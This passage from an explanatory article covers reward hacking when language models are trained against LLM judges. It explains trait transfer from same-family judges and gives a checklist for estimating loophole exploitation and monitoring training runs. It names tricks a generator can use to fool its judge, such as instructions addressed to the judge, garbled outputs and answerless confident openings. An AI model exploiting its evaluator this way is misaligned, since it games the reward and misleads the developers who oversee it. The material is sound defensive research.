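The mechanism is a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high and low together. For each list $c$, let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores. Let $k(c)$ be how much more probable the list becomes when the generator's weights shift slightly towards preferring the elephant. To a first approximation, one training step separates the twins in proportion to:

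$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(d(c),\,k(c)\big)$$

An invented example with four lists shows why the judge's origin matters:

| List | $k$ | $d$, judges built from the generator's own model | $d$, judges from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Covariance | | 0.2 | 0 |

The judges disagree as strongly in the second pair as in the first. In the first pair, the elephant judge favours lists that an elephant-loving generator would write more often, so rewarding those lists moves the generator towards elephants. In the second pair, the favoured lists are unrelated to the generator's direction of change, and the rewards' effects on the generator cancel out.

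The connection between an animal and the outputs its judge prefers can be superficial. With syllables, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, they slightly preferred larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Telling a judge that it hated the animal often left its number preferences largely intact, so part of the signal came from the animal's name being in the prompt.

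Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family, so using such a judge is a sensible precaution. It doesn't protect against blind spots that families share, as the former-state capitals show. The results may also depend on the reward, since a log probability can record tiny preferences that a score from 0 to 9 would round away. The generators were also far smaller than those in commercial use. Kim and Choi found the same pattern with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those dispositions reached the generator's answers. Measurements of $d$ and $k$ before training helped predict where this would happen.

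### A checklist for a run

Before training, a developer can estimate how often the generator will happen to use a known trick and be rewarded for it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) in effect multiplies the number of outputs per step, the share that use the trick, and the share of those that the judge accepts. If a step has 256 outputs, 4% use the trick and the judge accepts 10% of those, the generator is rewarded for the trick about once per step, or about 300 times in 300 steps. In that work, the generator exploited a deliberately flawed judge at about that scale. Useful tricks to test include empty or garbled outputs, a confident opening with no answer, copied text, and instructions addressed to the judge.

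During training, these measurements on a fixed set of a few hundred requests, repeated every 25 to 50 steps, cover the failures above:

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Training reward and the reference panel's score | The first rises while the second is flat or falls |
| Share of newly passed criteria that the panel rejects | It rises over several checkpoints |
| Panel's preference between the current and starting generator, without the rubric | The starting generator wins more often |
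| Accuracy on questions with known answers | It falls, or stays flat while the reward climbs |
| Refusals by category, on questions the generator could answer before training | One category jumps while the average stays level |
| Length, copied text, common openings and frequent phrases | One pattern spreads across unrelated requests |
| Outputs without a valid score | Their share grows |
| Judge's accuracy on new and on stored outputs | The first drops while the second holds |

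The reference judges should come from different model families than the training judge and the generator, and their verdicts should never enter a reward. Even so, a developer who uses these judges to pick checkpoints and settings gradually selects for whatever they overrate. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues more generally that a judge's score is valid only for systems that haven't adapted to that judge. The developer should therefore keep at least one more judge, a fresh set of requests and a group of people out of every decision until the final comparison.

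Other people should read outputs throughout the run, without seeing the scores. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a pattern that affects 3% of them. Readers should see many outputs side by side, because they can't notice repetition across outputs by reading only one. They should also read the highest-scoring outputs, where the judge's errors matter most.

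The stopping rule should be fixed in advance. A reasonable rule is to stop when the panel's score hasn't improved for several checkpoints or the exploitation rate has risen for several in a row, then go back to the checkpoint with the best panel score and test it on the fresh requests. Where known answers exist, they should outrank the panel's score. A sudden jump in reward is a reason to pause and read outputs even if the panel's score jumps too, because the generators that got undeserved high scores from their reference judge improved sharply on both the reward and that judge's score.
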